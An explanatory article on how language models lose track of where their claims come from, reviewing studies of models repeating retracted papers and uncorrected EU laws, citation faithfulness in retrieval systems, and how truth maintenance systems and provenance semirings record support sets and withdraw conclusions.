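# Recording sources and revising beliefs in language models

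## What is lost when a model learns a claim without its source

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a very large collection of documents, from which it learns many claims, meaning statements that can be true or false and that a model may assert. It generally doesn't learn a claim's provenance, which is a record of the sources (documents, datasets or speakers) the claim came from and the steps by which it came.

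Not knowing a claim's source usually causes no problems, but it matters when a journal retracts a paper, an author corrects a figure or a publisher deletes a dataset. A researcher with good notes can look up which claims relied on the withdrawn source, but a model's weights contain no such record. The models tested in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) identified only 12% to 18% of retracted articles as retracted.

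### Papers A, B and C

An invented example makes the problem concrete. Paper A reports that a certain drug lowers blood pressure. Paper B reports the same thing. Paper C, which doesn't mention the drug, reports that lower blood pressure reduces strokes. A reader puts these together and infers claim Z: the drug reduces strokes. Z is a derived claim, one that a reader infers from other claims and that no single source states. (A cardiologist might object that a drug can lower blood pressure and still do some other harm that cancels the benefit. Assume that the inference is sound; the difficulty lies elsewhere.)

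A support set is a group of source statements that together suffice for a claim. The claim Z has two, {A, C} and {B, C}.

Suppose the journal retracts A. The set {A, C} no longer supports Z, but {B, C} still does, so the reader should keep asserting Z with somewhat less confidence. A reader who dropped every claim that had ever depended on A would lose one that still has good support.

If the journal retracts C instead, neither set supports Z any longer, because both include C. The reader should then stop asserting Z, but should not assert that the drug fails to reduce strokes, because nobody has shown that either. The retraction doesn't affect the claim that the drug lowers blood pressure.

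The awkward case is the one where B turns out to have copied A's data. There are still two papers, but only one observation. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, give a rule for this: count the distinct observations behind the reports and ignore how many reports relay them. Their formula also shows how much is at stake. Say that A and B come from two laboratories, each with a record of eight correct results out of ten. Starting from a uniform prior over reliability, the chance that such a laboratory's next result is correct comes to (8 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 0.75. A reader who began at even odds on whether the drug lowers blood pressure should then hold these credences, a credence being a degree of belief between 0 and 1:

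| | B is independent of A | B copied A |
|---|---|---|
| Both papers stand | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| The journal retracts A | 0.75 | 0.50 |

In the bottom right-hand cell, the reader is only as confident in the claim as she was before she read the papers, although no one has retracted paper B. To get this right, she needs to know how the papers relate to each other, which she can't learn by counting them.

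Language models can mishandle repeated reports even when told that the reports share a source. Huang and colleagues trained two small models to judge evidence, then added eight reports that only relayed an earlier one and stated this in the prompts. Under the plain version of the training, these additions shifted the models' answers by about one unit of log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) on average. The measure ignores direction, but an upward shift of that size would raise a credence from 0.75 to about 0.89, nearly the level that a second independent paper would justify.

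### What training stores and what it doesn't

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. A number called a weight, or parameter, sets the strength of each connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. For a language model, a mistake is a poor guess at the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In an example from *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), a good model given the fragment "The Earth revolves around the ..." assigns a high probability to "sun" and very low probabilities to unrelated words.

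The training objective is short enough to write down. In the form that *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives, training searches for the weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K_i}\log p_\theta\left(x^{(i)}_k \mid x^{(i)}_1,\dots,x^{(i)}_{k-1}\right)$$

There are N documents, document i has K<sub>i</sub> tokens, and each term measures how improbable the model found the actual next token, given the tokens before it. The index i only numbers the documents and doesn't represent their sources, so renumbering them doesn't change the sum. A model scores just as well for predicting "lowers blood pressure" after the drug's name whether or not anything in its weights links those words to paper A.

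Training also makes sources harder to recover because it combines the effects of many passages in the same weights. A passage from A changes a very large number of weights by tiny amounts. A passage from B changes many of the same weights, probably in much the same direction, and so do millions of other passages. The final weights reflect the sum of these changes, with no record of the individual ones. Documents can also affect each other within a single training sequence. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, describe the usual practice of packing several documents into one sequence to make full use of the hardware, which can let the model predict words in one document partly from the text of an unrelated one. When they tried to teach a model to link facts to document labels, packing severely hurt the results until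 they blocked the model from using text from other documents in the sequence.

Developers also filter out duplicate text before training. This would catch B if it reprinted A word for word, but seems much less likely to catch it if B reported A's data in new words.

A model can still learn where a claim came from. Authors' names, journal titles and web addresses are tokens too, and the model has to predict them when they appear. If hundreds of articles name a famous trial alongside its result, the weights may well come to link the two, but ordinary training doesn't require the link. Khalifa and colleagues argue that models fail to give reliable citations because standard pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) neglects attribution.

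*Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) calls this loss source amnesia, a psychological term for remembering information but not where it came from. In its example, LLaMA-2 responded to a request for a citation with an article that didn't exist, then summarised it. The analogy is loose because a model may never have recorded the source, whereas a forgetful person may once have known it.

### What retrieval adds

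After training, the weights stay fixed unless someone trains the model further. A claim can also come from the context, which is the text the model is given when it answers, including the question, the instructions, the conversation so far and any attached documents. With retrieval, a search program finds passages in an outside collection and adds them to the context before the model answers. Developers use this to keep a system current without repeating pretraining. Retrieval is part of the system around the model, not the model itself. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, urges readers to distinguish the two. The distinction has practical importance when a source is withdrawn, because changing what the system can find does not change the weights.

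Retrieval gives readers passages they can check, because each has a known origin. Khalifa and colleagues see two major limitations. The model isn't guaranteed to have relied on those passages, and the method covers only the outside collection, not what the model learned in training. If a hospital deletes a paper from its database the day it is retracted, the search program can no longer return it. But a model that had already trained on the paper and press coverage of it may give the same answer as before, this time from its weights.

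### Four tasks under one name

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* that researchers use "attribution" for both generating citations and finding the training data behind an output, which are separate techniques. Handling a withdrawal requires finer distinctions between recording a source, tracing a claim, naming a source and revising a claim.

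A system records a claim's sources when it takes in the claim. For Z, a full record would list both support sets and note whether B depends on A. Some symbolic reasoning programs routinely keep such records. A language model's developer may have a complete list of the files in the training set, but that list doesn't show which files the model learned Z from.

When nobody has recorded a claim's source, the remaining option is tracing, which means working back from a claim the model asserts to the training documents responsible for it. For factual claims, this is usually called fact tracing. One common measure is influence, meaning how much the model's output would change if a training document were removed or given a different weight in training. A document's influence can differ from its support for a claim. If A and B are both in the training set, removing either one might change almost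 nothing, so each could show an influence near zero even though each supports the claim. A search for a document that states Z would also find nothing, because Z is a derived claim.

Naming a source, the part users see, means putting a citation in the answer. It is easy to mistake for tracing. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, adopt a distinction between correct and faithful citations. A citation is correct if the cited passage entails the claim, and faithful if the passage also helped cause the claim. To tell the two apart, they took answers a model had given with retrieved passages, picked a value that appeared in both the answer and the passages (typically a date), replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original value, they counted the claim as coming from the weights.

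Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of classifiable claims came from the model's weights rather than from the passages. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from the weights carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages. The standard automatic check, in which a second model judges whether the passages support a claim, did no better than chance at distinguishing the two kinds of claim.

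The exact rates deserve some caution. For one model the figure was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off, which suggests that an implausible edit itself makes the model answer from its weights in some cases. The models were also small by current standards, with at most about 15 billion parameters, and the rate rose with size in the one model family the team tested at several sizes. The qualitative finding that a citation can point to a good paper that had nothing to do with the answer seems more reliable than any single percentage.

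Asking a model where its answer came from doesn't settle the question either. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) had models answer a question with a one-sentence document in view, then report whether the answer came from the document or from their own knowledge. The reports depended on an internal state carried over from answering, not just on which document was still visible, so they weren't just after-the-fact guesses. But the experiments don't show whether that state reflects that the model used the document or only that the document was available.

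After a source is withdrawn, revising a model means working out which claims should go and then making the model stop asserting them. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026), which concerns databases of facts that AI agents build from documents, identifies an easy mistake in the first step, which is to judge an entry by whether some evidence supports it. Whether to keep the entry depends on whether the system that built it would still have produced it from the remaining evidence.

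The second part can go wrong separately. Knowledge editing changes a trained model's weights so that it asserts a different claim. If it were used after A was retracted, it could make the model deny that the drug lowers blood pressure, even though B still independently supports that claim. Unlearning changes a model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been used. Applied to C, it might weaken the general claim about blood pressure and strokes but leave Z intact, if the model had also learned Z directly from a news story that drew the same inference.

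### Belief without an inner life

The "belief" a model is supposed to give up is its stable tendency to assert a claim and to reason from it. This definition is functional and makes no assumption about inner experience.

Shanahan would have reservations about saying that a model has beliefs. He argues that a bare language model only predicts sequences, and that it "encodes" knowledge as an encyclopedia does, without believing any of it. For such a model, completing a sentence about Neil Armstrong and the Moon is the same kind of operation as completing one about Frodo and the Shire. In a later clarification, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he allows that less caution is needed as systems gain abilities such as retrieving web pages and running code. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes conditions that a model's internal representation would have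 to meet to count as a belief. The functional sense of belief is compatible with either position, since it concerns only what the model does.

A model that has learned a claim without its source has something close to what the philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, calls a quasi-belief. Chalmers concedes that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has some. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this makes the claim that a system has quasi-beliefs purely descriptive. The objection has force against a theory of machine minds, but a description is most of what someone needs to know what a model will keep asserting after a retraction.

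Attributing degrees of belief to a model is useful only if it helps predict what the model does, and there is evidence that it can. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave each model 16 differently worded requests about each of 500 cases in three fields, such as whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. From some of the responses, they inferred one hidden number per case, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. These were yes-or-no questions about material in the prompt, so the result may not hold for claims like Z that a model learned in training.

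*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines claims that researchers have deliberately trained into a model. It tests whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether the network represents the claim internally as it represents true statements. These tests can give different results. One model, trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it actually weakens with the square), used the false law to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Belief in this sense therefore comes in degrees, and a single question is a poor test of it. After C is retracted, a model might stop asserting Z when a user asks about it directly but still recommend the drug to patients at risk of a stroke, in which case the revision has only partly worked.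 Whether norms of rationality apply to such beliefs is also disputed.

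## What models say about corrected and retracted sources

A model can learn about a withdrawal in training only if the training data mention it. Official corrections make this easier to check because they state exactly which words were wrong and what should replace them. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched four public datasets for errors in European Union laws and Internet standards that the responsible bodies had since corrected, and for scientific papers that journals had retracted.

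### Corrections that never reach the training data

When the EU finds a mistake in a published law, it issues a notice called a corrigendum that gives the correct wording, and leaves the original publication unchanged. For example, the French text of Directive 2002/15/EC first required certain records to be kept for at least one year, and a corrigendum changed this to two.

Gracia could test 2,082 such corrections against EurlexResources, a training dataset of EU legal texts. The dataset still had the erroneous wording for 1,989 of them (95.5%). This mostly reflects its builders' choice to use laws as first published, and Gracia found no corrigenda in the files he checked. The figure also depends on a search rule that he changed after the first version failed its accuracy check, though the new rule passed on a fresh sample.

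Many of the errors are minor. In a random sample of 100 corrections, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a provision. Scope is the most debatable of these categories, and excluding it leaves only 20 corrections.

The errors also spread beyond official texts, but less often. Gracia found web pages repeating at least 124 of 1,764 corrected legal errors (7%) in FineWeb-2, a large collection of web text, and 113 of the 124 appeared on sites not run by the EU. In a sample of a related collection, FineWeb, he found copies of 60 of 2,321 verified errors from the documents that define Internet standards. One of these gives the number of a network setting as 51 instead of 53, a mistake a programmer could copy straight into software. The evidence on standards is weak because the count depends heavily on which date is used. Gracia counted only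 pages collected more than a month after someone reported the error. When he used the date the correction was last updated instead, he found copies of only 2 errors.

Retracted papers are much more common. Gracia matched titles and years to estimate that peS2o, a collection of scientific papers prepared for training language models, contains about 12,200 of the 38,422 retracted papers he searched for, including nearly half of those in health and biology. He then checked a sample of 145 and found that for 79% nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction, so a model trained only on peS2o could not learn that those papers had been retracted.

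The claims in the 12,200 papers are not necessarily all false. Among the retraction notices he matched, about 27% cited errors or unreliable results, 7% falsified or fabricated data, 11% plagiarism, and 10% duplicate publication (a notice can give several reasons). If paper A in the earlier example had plagiarised a sound study, the journal would be right to retract it, but the drug would still lower blood pressure. A reader needs to know why a paper was retracted to decide which of its claims to stop asserting.

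### What models answer about corrected laws

To test whether models repeat the errors, Gracia wrote 59 questions about serious corrections, each with a different answer in the original and corrected texts. He asked five models, with about 7 billion to 235 billion parameters, to answer them without any documents. In 167 of the 295 responses, the model gave neither version, and in one it said that it didn't know. Of the 127 responses that gave one of the two versions, 57 (45%) gave the erroneous one. The plausible range is 31% to 60%, after accounting for all five models answering the same questions. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

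A rate of 45% is about what guessing would produce, so it is better evidence of missing knowledge than of learned errors. The study had no control questions about uncorrected passages, so we can't tell whether the models would do better on equally obscure details of law that were never corrected. The kind of correction seemed to matter. Models gave the erroneous version in 53% of committed answers about scope, but in 32% of the others. They may have learned some of the corrected texts, or a corrected figure or authority may be easier to guess because it makes more sense.

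Guessing looks like a poor explanation for the answers to some questions. All five models said that a test for plastic materials that touch food isn't mandatory, which matches the original text of the regulation, but the corrected text makes the test mandatory. All five gave the erroneous version on three questions and the corrected version on six.

Gracia next showed the models both versions of each passage and asked which was correct and currently applied. He did this in three ways, asking twice each time and reversing the order of the versions the second time.

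| What the model saw | Corrected version chosen |
|---|---|
| The two passages alone | 53.4% |
| The passages, with the name of the law and the location of the passage | 53.4% |
| The same, with each version dated and labelled as the original or the corrigendum | 92.9% |

Without labels, the models mostly responded to the order of the passages. The four larger ones chose whichever passage came second 82% to 95% of the time. A model that always chose the second passage would score exactly 50%, because the corrected version came second in half of the trials. Across these four models, a model picked the same version in both orders in only 44 of 236 cases. Naming the law didn't help, which suggests that the models had no usable memory linking the law to its correction.

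With labels, the four larger models chose the corrected version 99% to 100% of the time, and the smallest, Mistral 7B, chose it 65% of the time. So the larger models failed in the first two conditions because they lacked information about which passage was which, not because they had difficulty with the idea that a corrigendum overrides the original.

The labelled test was easy, though. The prompt explained that one version came from a corrigendum, and the label showed which, so a model could succeed just by matching words. People asking about a law seldom have both versions, and anyone who had them with labels would have little need for the model. The test also doesn't show whether labels would help in training data. Gracia recommends adding them so that dataset builders can drop, replace or flag corrected texts, but he measured only the effect of labels in a prompt.

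### The missing link from dataset to answer

Gracia found no support for a version of the idea that models give outdated answers because they trained on uncorrected texts. He compared a model trained on MultiLegalPile, a collection that includes EurlexResources, with the same model before that training. Both were masked language models, which predict hidden words in a text, so he could measure the probability each assigned to the original and corrected wording of 1,602 passages. He had predicted that the legally trained model would rate the erroneous version as more probable more often than the earlier model did, by at least 5 percentage points. It did so in 53.0% of pairs, compared with 54.6% for the earlier model, a difference that chance could easily explain.

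One null result with one older kind of model doesn't rule out the link. Changing a single word in a single law may have too small an effect for this method to detect, even if heavily repeated errors do affect what models assert. For now, it is reasonable to guess that these datasets cause these answers, but the study doesn't support that guess.

There are other reasons for caution. Gracia worked alone and co-founded Loxyn, a company that develops the measurement instrument he used as well as knowledge tools for businesses. One AI model, Claude, wrote the questions, classified the corrections and judged the answers. A law student reviewed the legal examples and six model answers, but no human reviewed the other cases. Six of the study's control checks failed. Gracia reports these failures and has published the readings, which makes the work easier to check than most, but nobody else appears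 to have repeated it yet. The dataset counts seem the most dependable part, because anyone can check whether a passage is in a public file.

### Retracted papers that models fail to recognise

Retractions provide a more direct test, since one can ask a model whether a journal has retracted a given paper. Mike Thelwall did this for *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, using 161 articles that had attracted unusual attention in the news and online. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the three models' training data ended. The models (GPT OSS 120B, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1) were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and had no web access. Given each article's title and abstract, they identified only the 12% to 18% mentioned earlier as retracted and classified the rest as not retracted.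 The results would presumably be worse for less famous papers.

All three models recognised the same 14 articles as retracted, whereas independent guesses at their individual rates would have produced an overlap of about 0.5 articles, so they weren't answering at random. Training seems to leave some trace of the best-known retractions. When a model missed one, its explanation was often that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, as though the question were only about that text. Some of these models may have learned about more of the retractions than the question brought out.

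Even when a model correctly identified a retracted paper, it usually got the details wrong. Gemma 3 attributed the retraction of a well-known paper on superconductivity partly to data fabrication. The journal's notice instead cited the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing. A reader could not have relied on the model's answer to work out which of the paper's claims might still hold.

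Thelwall also asked about 34,070 articles that journals had not retracted, and false alarms were very rare. Given the full texts, the models wrongly reported a retraction 55 times and answered correctly 48,977 times. They gave no usable answer in almost 47,000 other full-text cases, so these figures cover only about half of the full-text attempts. Given only titles and abstracts, they raised 28 false alarms. Some false alarms included an invented retraction notice with a journal, a reference number and a list of papers that the article had supposedly copied.

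A model that nearly always answers "no" will raise few false alarms, but that low rate may not hold when an author is notorious. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test by Konradin Metze and colleagues, who gave 21 chatbots a list of references to check. The list included retracted and valid papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a record number of retractions, and papers by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers, but only about 4.5% of the papers by his namesakes. The chatbots seem to have flagged some papers because of who wrote them, which could lead a reader to discard claims that still have support.

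Users seldom ask about retractions. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess the quality of 217 articles, 30 times each. Most of the articles had been retracted, and the rest had mostly been corrected or were subject to other concerns. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. The team then extracted 61 claims from retracted articles, leaving out those retracted only for duplication or ethical violations, and asked whether each claim was true. About two-thirds of the answers were at least partly positive. Some of those claims may well be true despite the retractions, but one concerned the "earliest known" species of cheetah, which researchers had named from a single forged fossil in a paper retracted in 2012.

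An accident in the same study supports the idea that models can use a warning included in their input. The team mistakenly submitted two articles with a retraction notice in place of the abstract. ChatGPT gave the two articles average scores of 1.01 and 1.13 out of 4, whereas 73% of the articles in the main set scored above 3.

### Whether searching the web repairs the failure

Search could supply the missing warning, and tests suggest that it sometimes does. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, put 93 questions to three assistants. Each question gave a conclusion from a retracted stem-cell paper and asked which study had reached it. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and pointed out the retraction in 46 or 47 of them (the published counts differ). Grok 3 used retracted papers in 69 answers and mentioned the retraction in 32 of those. These rates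 are far above those of the open-weight models, although the questions were different and the study didn't separate the effect of search from that of memory. DeepSeek-v3 used only one retracted paper, because it invented references in 82 of its answers.

*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test with less encouraging results. Between June and September 2025, the researchers tested nine free assistants on 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then whether the journal had retracted it and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, with all five answers correct for 8 of the 15 papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which their makers market for research, didn't get all five right for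 any paper. In the overviews and lists of articles, the share of retracted papers that appeared without a warning ranged from 13% for Microsoft Copilot to 53% for SciSpace.

The specialised tools did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest this is because several of them search their own fixed databases, which their makers don't regularly update with new retractions. Such a tool can retrieve a real paper and cite it accurately without retrieving its retraction notice.

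The best evidence for this explanation is a change to one product. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) reports a test in June of that year with questions based on 21 retracted papers. Consensus cited 18 of them, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without a warning. Consensus then began using retraction data from publishers, web crawling and the Retraction Watch database, and in August it cited only five of the same papers. Other parts of the product may also have changed over the summer, but the drop was large and didn't require removing the retracted claims from a model's weights.

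How well known a retraction is probably matters too. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, the librarian Aaron Tay describes testing eight AI research assistants on a single, well-publicised retracted paper about mentoring. Several flagged the retraction, including web-based "deep research" modes and Ai2 ScholarQA, which had done badly on the 21 medical papers.

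Searching therefore fixes part of the problem, and how much it fixes depends on whether the system retrieves the paper's current status along with its text. None of these studies compared the same model with search on and off, which is the obvious next experiment. Most of the results also describe free products from 2025. Newer ones may do better, but they still make this kind of mistake. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (October 2026), McIntosh and Agrawal describe asking ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a paper that the journal had retracted in April 2017, about nine years earlier, and didn't mention the retraction. This is one anecdote, so it doesn't show how often the mistake happens.

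Better retraction data would help, up to a point. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, told MIT Technology Review that he wouldn't call even its database comprehensive, because accurate entries require manual work. Publishers label withdrawn papers in different ways, and copies without retraction notices persist on preprint servers and personal websites. Tay adds that users upload papers themselves. If someone saved a PDF before the retraction and asks an assistant to summarise it, the file will contain no warning, and the assistant will detect the retraction only if it looks the paper up elsewhere.

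## How symbolic systems record reasons and withdraw conclusions

Retracting a paper leaves open what should happen to the claims that people or programs inferred from it. Programs that can work this out existed decades before language models. They are symbolic, meaning that they store each claim as a separate entry and derive new claims by explicit rules, so they can also store the reasons for each entry.

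### Doyle's truth maintenance system

Early problem-solving programs often had to guess. When a guess led to a contradiction, the program needed to know which conclusions to drop. The simplest remedy, chronological backtracking, undoes everything since the last guess, including results unrelated to the mistake. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) illustrates the waste with a toy puzzle that has three unknowns, each either 0 or 1. Trying every combination takes 24 time-consuming calculations. Chronological backtracking takes 14, but a program with better records could skip eight of those.

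*Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) proposed that a program record a justification for each of its beliefs. The program can then update its beliefs piecemeal when it retracts a hypothesis, and can pinpoint the assumptions behind any belief. Doyle published the best-known version of this approach in 1979. In it, a problem solver draws inferences, while a truth maintenance system (TMS) only keeps track of what depends on what.

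The TMS creates a node for each claim. A justification is a recorded inference step from some nodes to another. The earlier example of the drug and papers A, B and C needs six nodes:

| Node | Justifications |
|---|---|
| Paper A's finding | none needed (a premise) |
| Paper B's finding | none needed (a premise) |
| Paper C's finding | none needed (a premise) |
| The drug lowers blood pressure | A's finding; or B's finding |
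| Lower blood pressure reduces strokes | C's finding |
| Z: the drug reduces strokes | the two claims above, together |

Every node is either *in* (believed) or *out* (not believed). A node is in if at least one of its justifications is valid. Being out is only a lack of belief, so a statement and its negation can both be out.

A node can have several valid justifications, and the TMS picks one as its current support. Suppose it picked A's finding to support the blood pressure claim, and the journal then retracts A. The premise goes out. The TMS follows its links forward to the blood pressure claim, which has lost its current support, and on to Z. It then finds another valid justification for the claim in B's finding, so the claim and Z are both in. If the TMS had picked B's finding first, it would have had nothing to repair. If C is retracted instead, the claim about strokes goes out because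 it has no other justification. Z goes out with it, and the blood pressure claim stays in.

The search for a replacement has to avoid circular reasoning. Suppose someone also recorded the reverse inference, from "the drug reduces strokes" to "the drug lowers blood pressure". If journals retracted both A and B, each of these claims would still appear to be justified by the other. Doyle's system therefore requires well-founded support, a chain of reasons that never passes through the claim it supports.

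A justification can also include exceptions. It has an inlist of nodes that must be in and an outlist of nodes that must be out. For example, a justification for A's finding could have "the journal published A" on its inlist and "the journal retracted A" on its outlist. The program would then mark the finding as in by default and as out once the retraction was recorded, without anyone deleting an entry. This suits scientific publishing, since a journal normally retracts a paper by issuing a notice and leaves the paper in the record.

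Exceptions make the labels harder to maintain. If a claim's only justification requires that the same claim be out, neither label is consistent, and a program that doesn't check for this can loop forever. De Kleer complains that checking for such loops takes a lot of computation, and that a claim can switch between in and out many times before the labels stop changing.

He also objects that Doyle's system can hold only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. When it derives a contradiction, it traces the reasons back to the assumptions responsible and chooses one to retract. The tracing is an improvement on chronological backtracking. But if two papers conflict, the system must accept one before it can continue, and comparing the consequences of each is awkward.

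### Labels that list every support set

De Kleer had worked on programs that find faults in electronic circuits. Such a program starts by assuming that each component works, predicts voltages and compares them with measurements. When predictions conflict, at least one of the assumptions behind them must be wrong, but the conflict alone doesn't show which one. So the program needs to reason under several incompatible assumptions at once.

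His assumption-based TMS (ATMS) makes this possible by storing a label with each claim. The label lists the alternative sets of assumptions, which he calls environments, from which the claim follows. If the assumptions are that particular papers are sound, an environment is what the opening example called a support set. DeCoste (1991) gives the four conditions that a label must meet:

- It is consistent, so no listed set contains a known contradiction.
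- It is sound, so the claim follows from each listed set.
- It is complete, so any consistent set from which the claim follows includes one of the listed sets.
- It is minimal, so no listed set includes another.

The ATMS computes labels from the justifications. When a claim is inferred from several others, the ATMS takes every combination of one support set from each of their labels and forms the union of the sets in each combination. If a claim has several justifications, the ATMS pools the resulting sets. It then removes any that are inconsistent or redundant.

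The blood pressure claim has the label {{A}, {B}}, because either paper is enough to support it. The claim about strokes has the label {{C}}. Combining these labels gives the sets {A, C} and {B, C}. Neither set includes the other, so both stay, and the label of Z is {{A, C}, {B, C}}.

De Kleer's worked example illustrates the removal step. (Its letters stand for assumptions, not for the papers.) One claim has the label {{A, B}, {B, C, D}}, another has {{A, C}, {D, E}}, and the program has already recorded that A, B and E can't all hold. To label a new claim that follows from these two together, the program combines each set in the first label with each set in the second, which gives {A, B, C}, {A, B, D, E}, {A, B, C, D} and {B, C, D, E}. It removes {A, B, D, E} because that set contains the known contradiction, and {A, B, C, D} because {A, B, C} already suffices. The new claim's label is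 therefore {{A, B, C}, {B, C, D, E}}.

With labels in place, handling a withdrawal takes only a comparison of sets. Let L(Z) be the label of Z and W the set of withdrawn sources. Then

$$Z \text{ still stands} \iff S \cap W = \varnothing \text{ for at least one } S \in L(Z).$$

Z is kept if at least one of its support sets contains no withdrawn source. When W = {A}, Z is kept because neither B nor C, which form one of its support sets, has been withdrawn. When W = {C}, Z is removed because both support sets contain C. Withdrawing A and B together also removes Z, even though C has not been withdrawn.

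The program doesn't have to search for alternative reasons during a withdrawal, because it found them all when it built the label. The order in which the papers arrived doesn't matter either, whereas order largely determined the answers of the models that Gracia asked to choose between original and corrected laws.

If B copied A's data, a label that lists papers will still be {{A, C}, {B, C}}, and the system will wrongly keep Z when A's data turn out to be fabricated. The remedy is to treat the shared dataset, O, as the assumption. Both papers' findings then rest on O, the label of Z becomes {{O, C}}, and withdrawing O removes Z. A retraction for some other reason, such as plagiarised text, would leave O in place. The label is no harder to compute, but someone has to record that the two papers share a dataset.

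De Kleer recommends attaching an extra assumption, meaning roughly "this step is sound", to any justification the user may later want to withdraw. To withdraw the justification, the user declares that assumption contradictory, and the program removes every support set that contains it. Deleting the justification outright can take a lot of computation, because the program may have used it to derive contradictions. If those contradictions no longer hold, the program has to restore support sets that it had discarded, possibly in every label it stores.

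Labels can also become very long, because n assumptions can form 2<sup>n</sup> different sets. De Kleer argues that the method is still practical with 1,000 assumptions, since real problems rarely require the program to consider more than a tiny fraction of the possible sets. But a well-supported claim can still have a long label. If a conclusion needs ten intermediate claims and each has two independent papers behind it, the 20 papers form 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, minimal support sets.

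### The same calculation as algebra

Database researchers reached a similar solution while looking for a way to show users where a query result came from. A query combines rows from stored tables into new rows. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) shows why listing all the input rows that contributed to a result isn't enough.

In their example, a query returns two results, (d, e) and (f, e), and both have the same list of contributing rows, r and s. But the query can produce (d, e) from r alone and (f, e) from s alone. Someone who stops trusting r should drop (d, e) and keep (f, e), but can't work that out from the lists. A list of Z's sources has the same defect, because it would contain A, B and C without showing that losing C matters more than losing A.

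Their solution is to write the provenance of each result as a polynomial. Multiplication means that the query used two inputs jointly, and addition means that it could use either. For Z, this gives

$$(A + B)\,C = AC + BC.$$

To withdraw a source, set its variable to 0. Setting the others to 1 then counts the ways of deriving Z that remain:

| Withdrawn | Calculation | Derivations left |
|---|---|---|
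| Nothing | (1 + 1) × 1 | 2 |
| A | (0 + 1) × 1 | 1 |
| C | (1 + 1) × 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (0 + 0) × 1 | 0 |

The query result (d, e) has the polynomial 2r² + rs, and (f, e) has 2s² + rs. The term 2r² means that two derivations of (d, e) each use row r twice. If r is set to 0, the polynomial for (d, e) becomes 0 and the polynomial for (f, e) becomes 2s².

The calculation relies on a few rules of ordinary arithmetic. The order of adding or multiplying doesn't matter, multiplication distributes over addition, adding 0 or multiplying by 1 changes nothing, and multiplying by 0 gives 0. A structure that obeys these rules is called a commutative semiring, and it doesn't need subtraction. Green and colleagues prove that the standard equivalences between queries hold for annotated tables exactly when the annotations form a commutative semiring. Because of the distributive rule, for instance, a database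 ends up with the same record whether it pools the reports from A and B before combining them with C, or combines each with C and then pools the results.

The main advantage of the algebra is that other values can replace the 0s and 1s. *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance* (Tannen, 2017) illustrates this with two zoologists' notes, one on what cats eat (mice and rats) and one on what colours those animals are. A third person infers that cats eat something grey, either because they eat mice and some mice are grey, or because they eat rats and some rats are grey. If each entry in the notes has a confidence score, one can multiply the scores within each derivation and take the larger product, which here is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 rather than 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. With prices in place of scores, the same polynomial gives the cheapest way to buy the data behind the conclusion.

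The polynomial records which derivations exist, but someone still has to choose a sensible way to weigh them. Taking the larger product ignores agreement between sources, so a second independent paper of equal quality leaves the score unchanged. In the opening example, however, such a paper raised the reader's credence.

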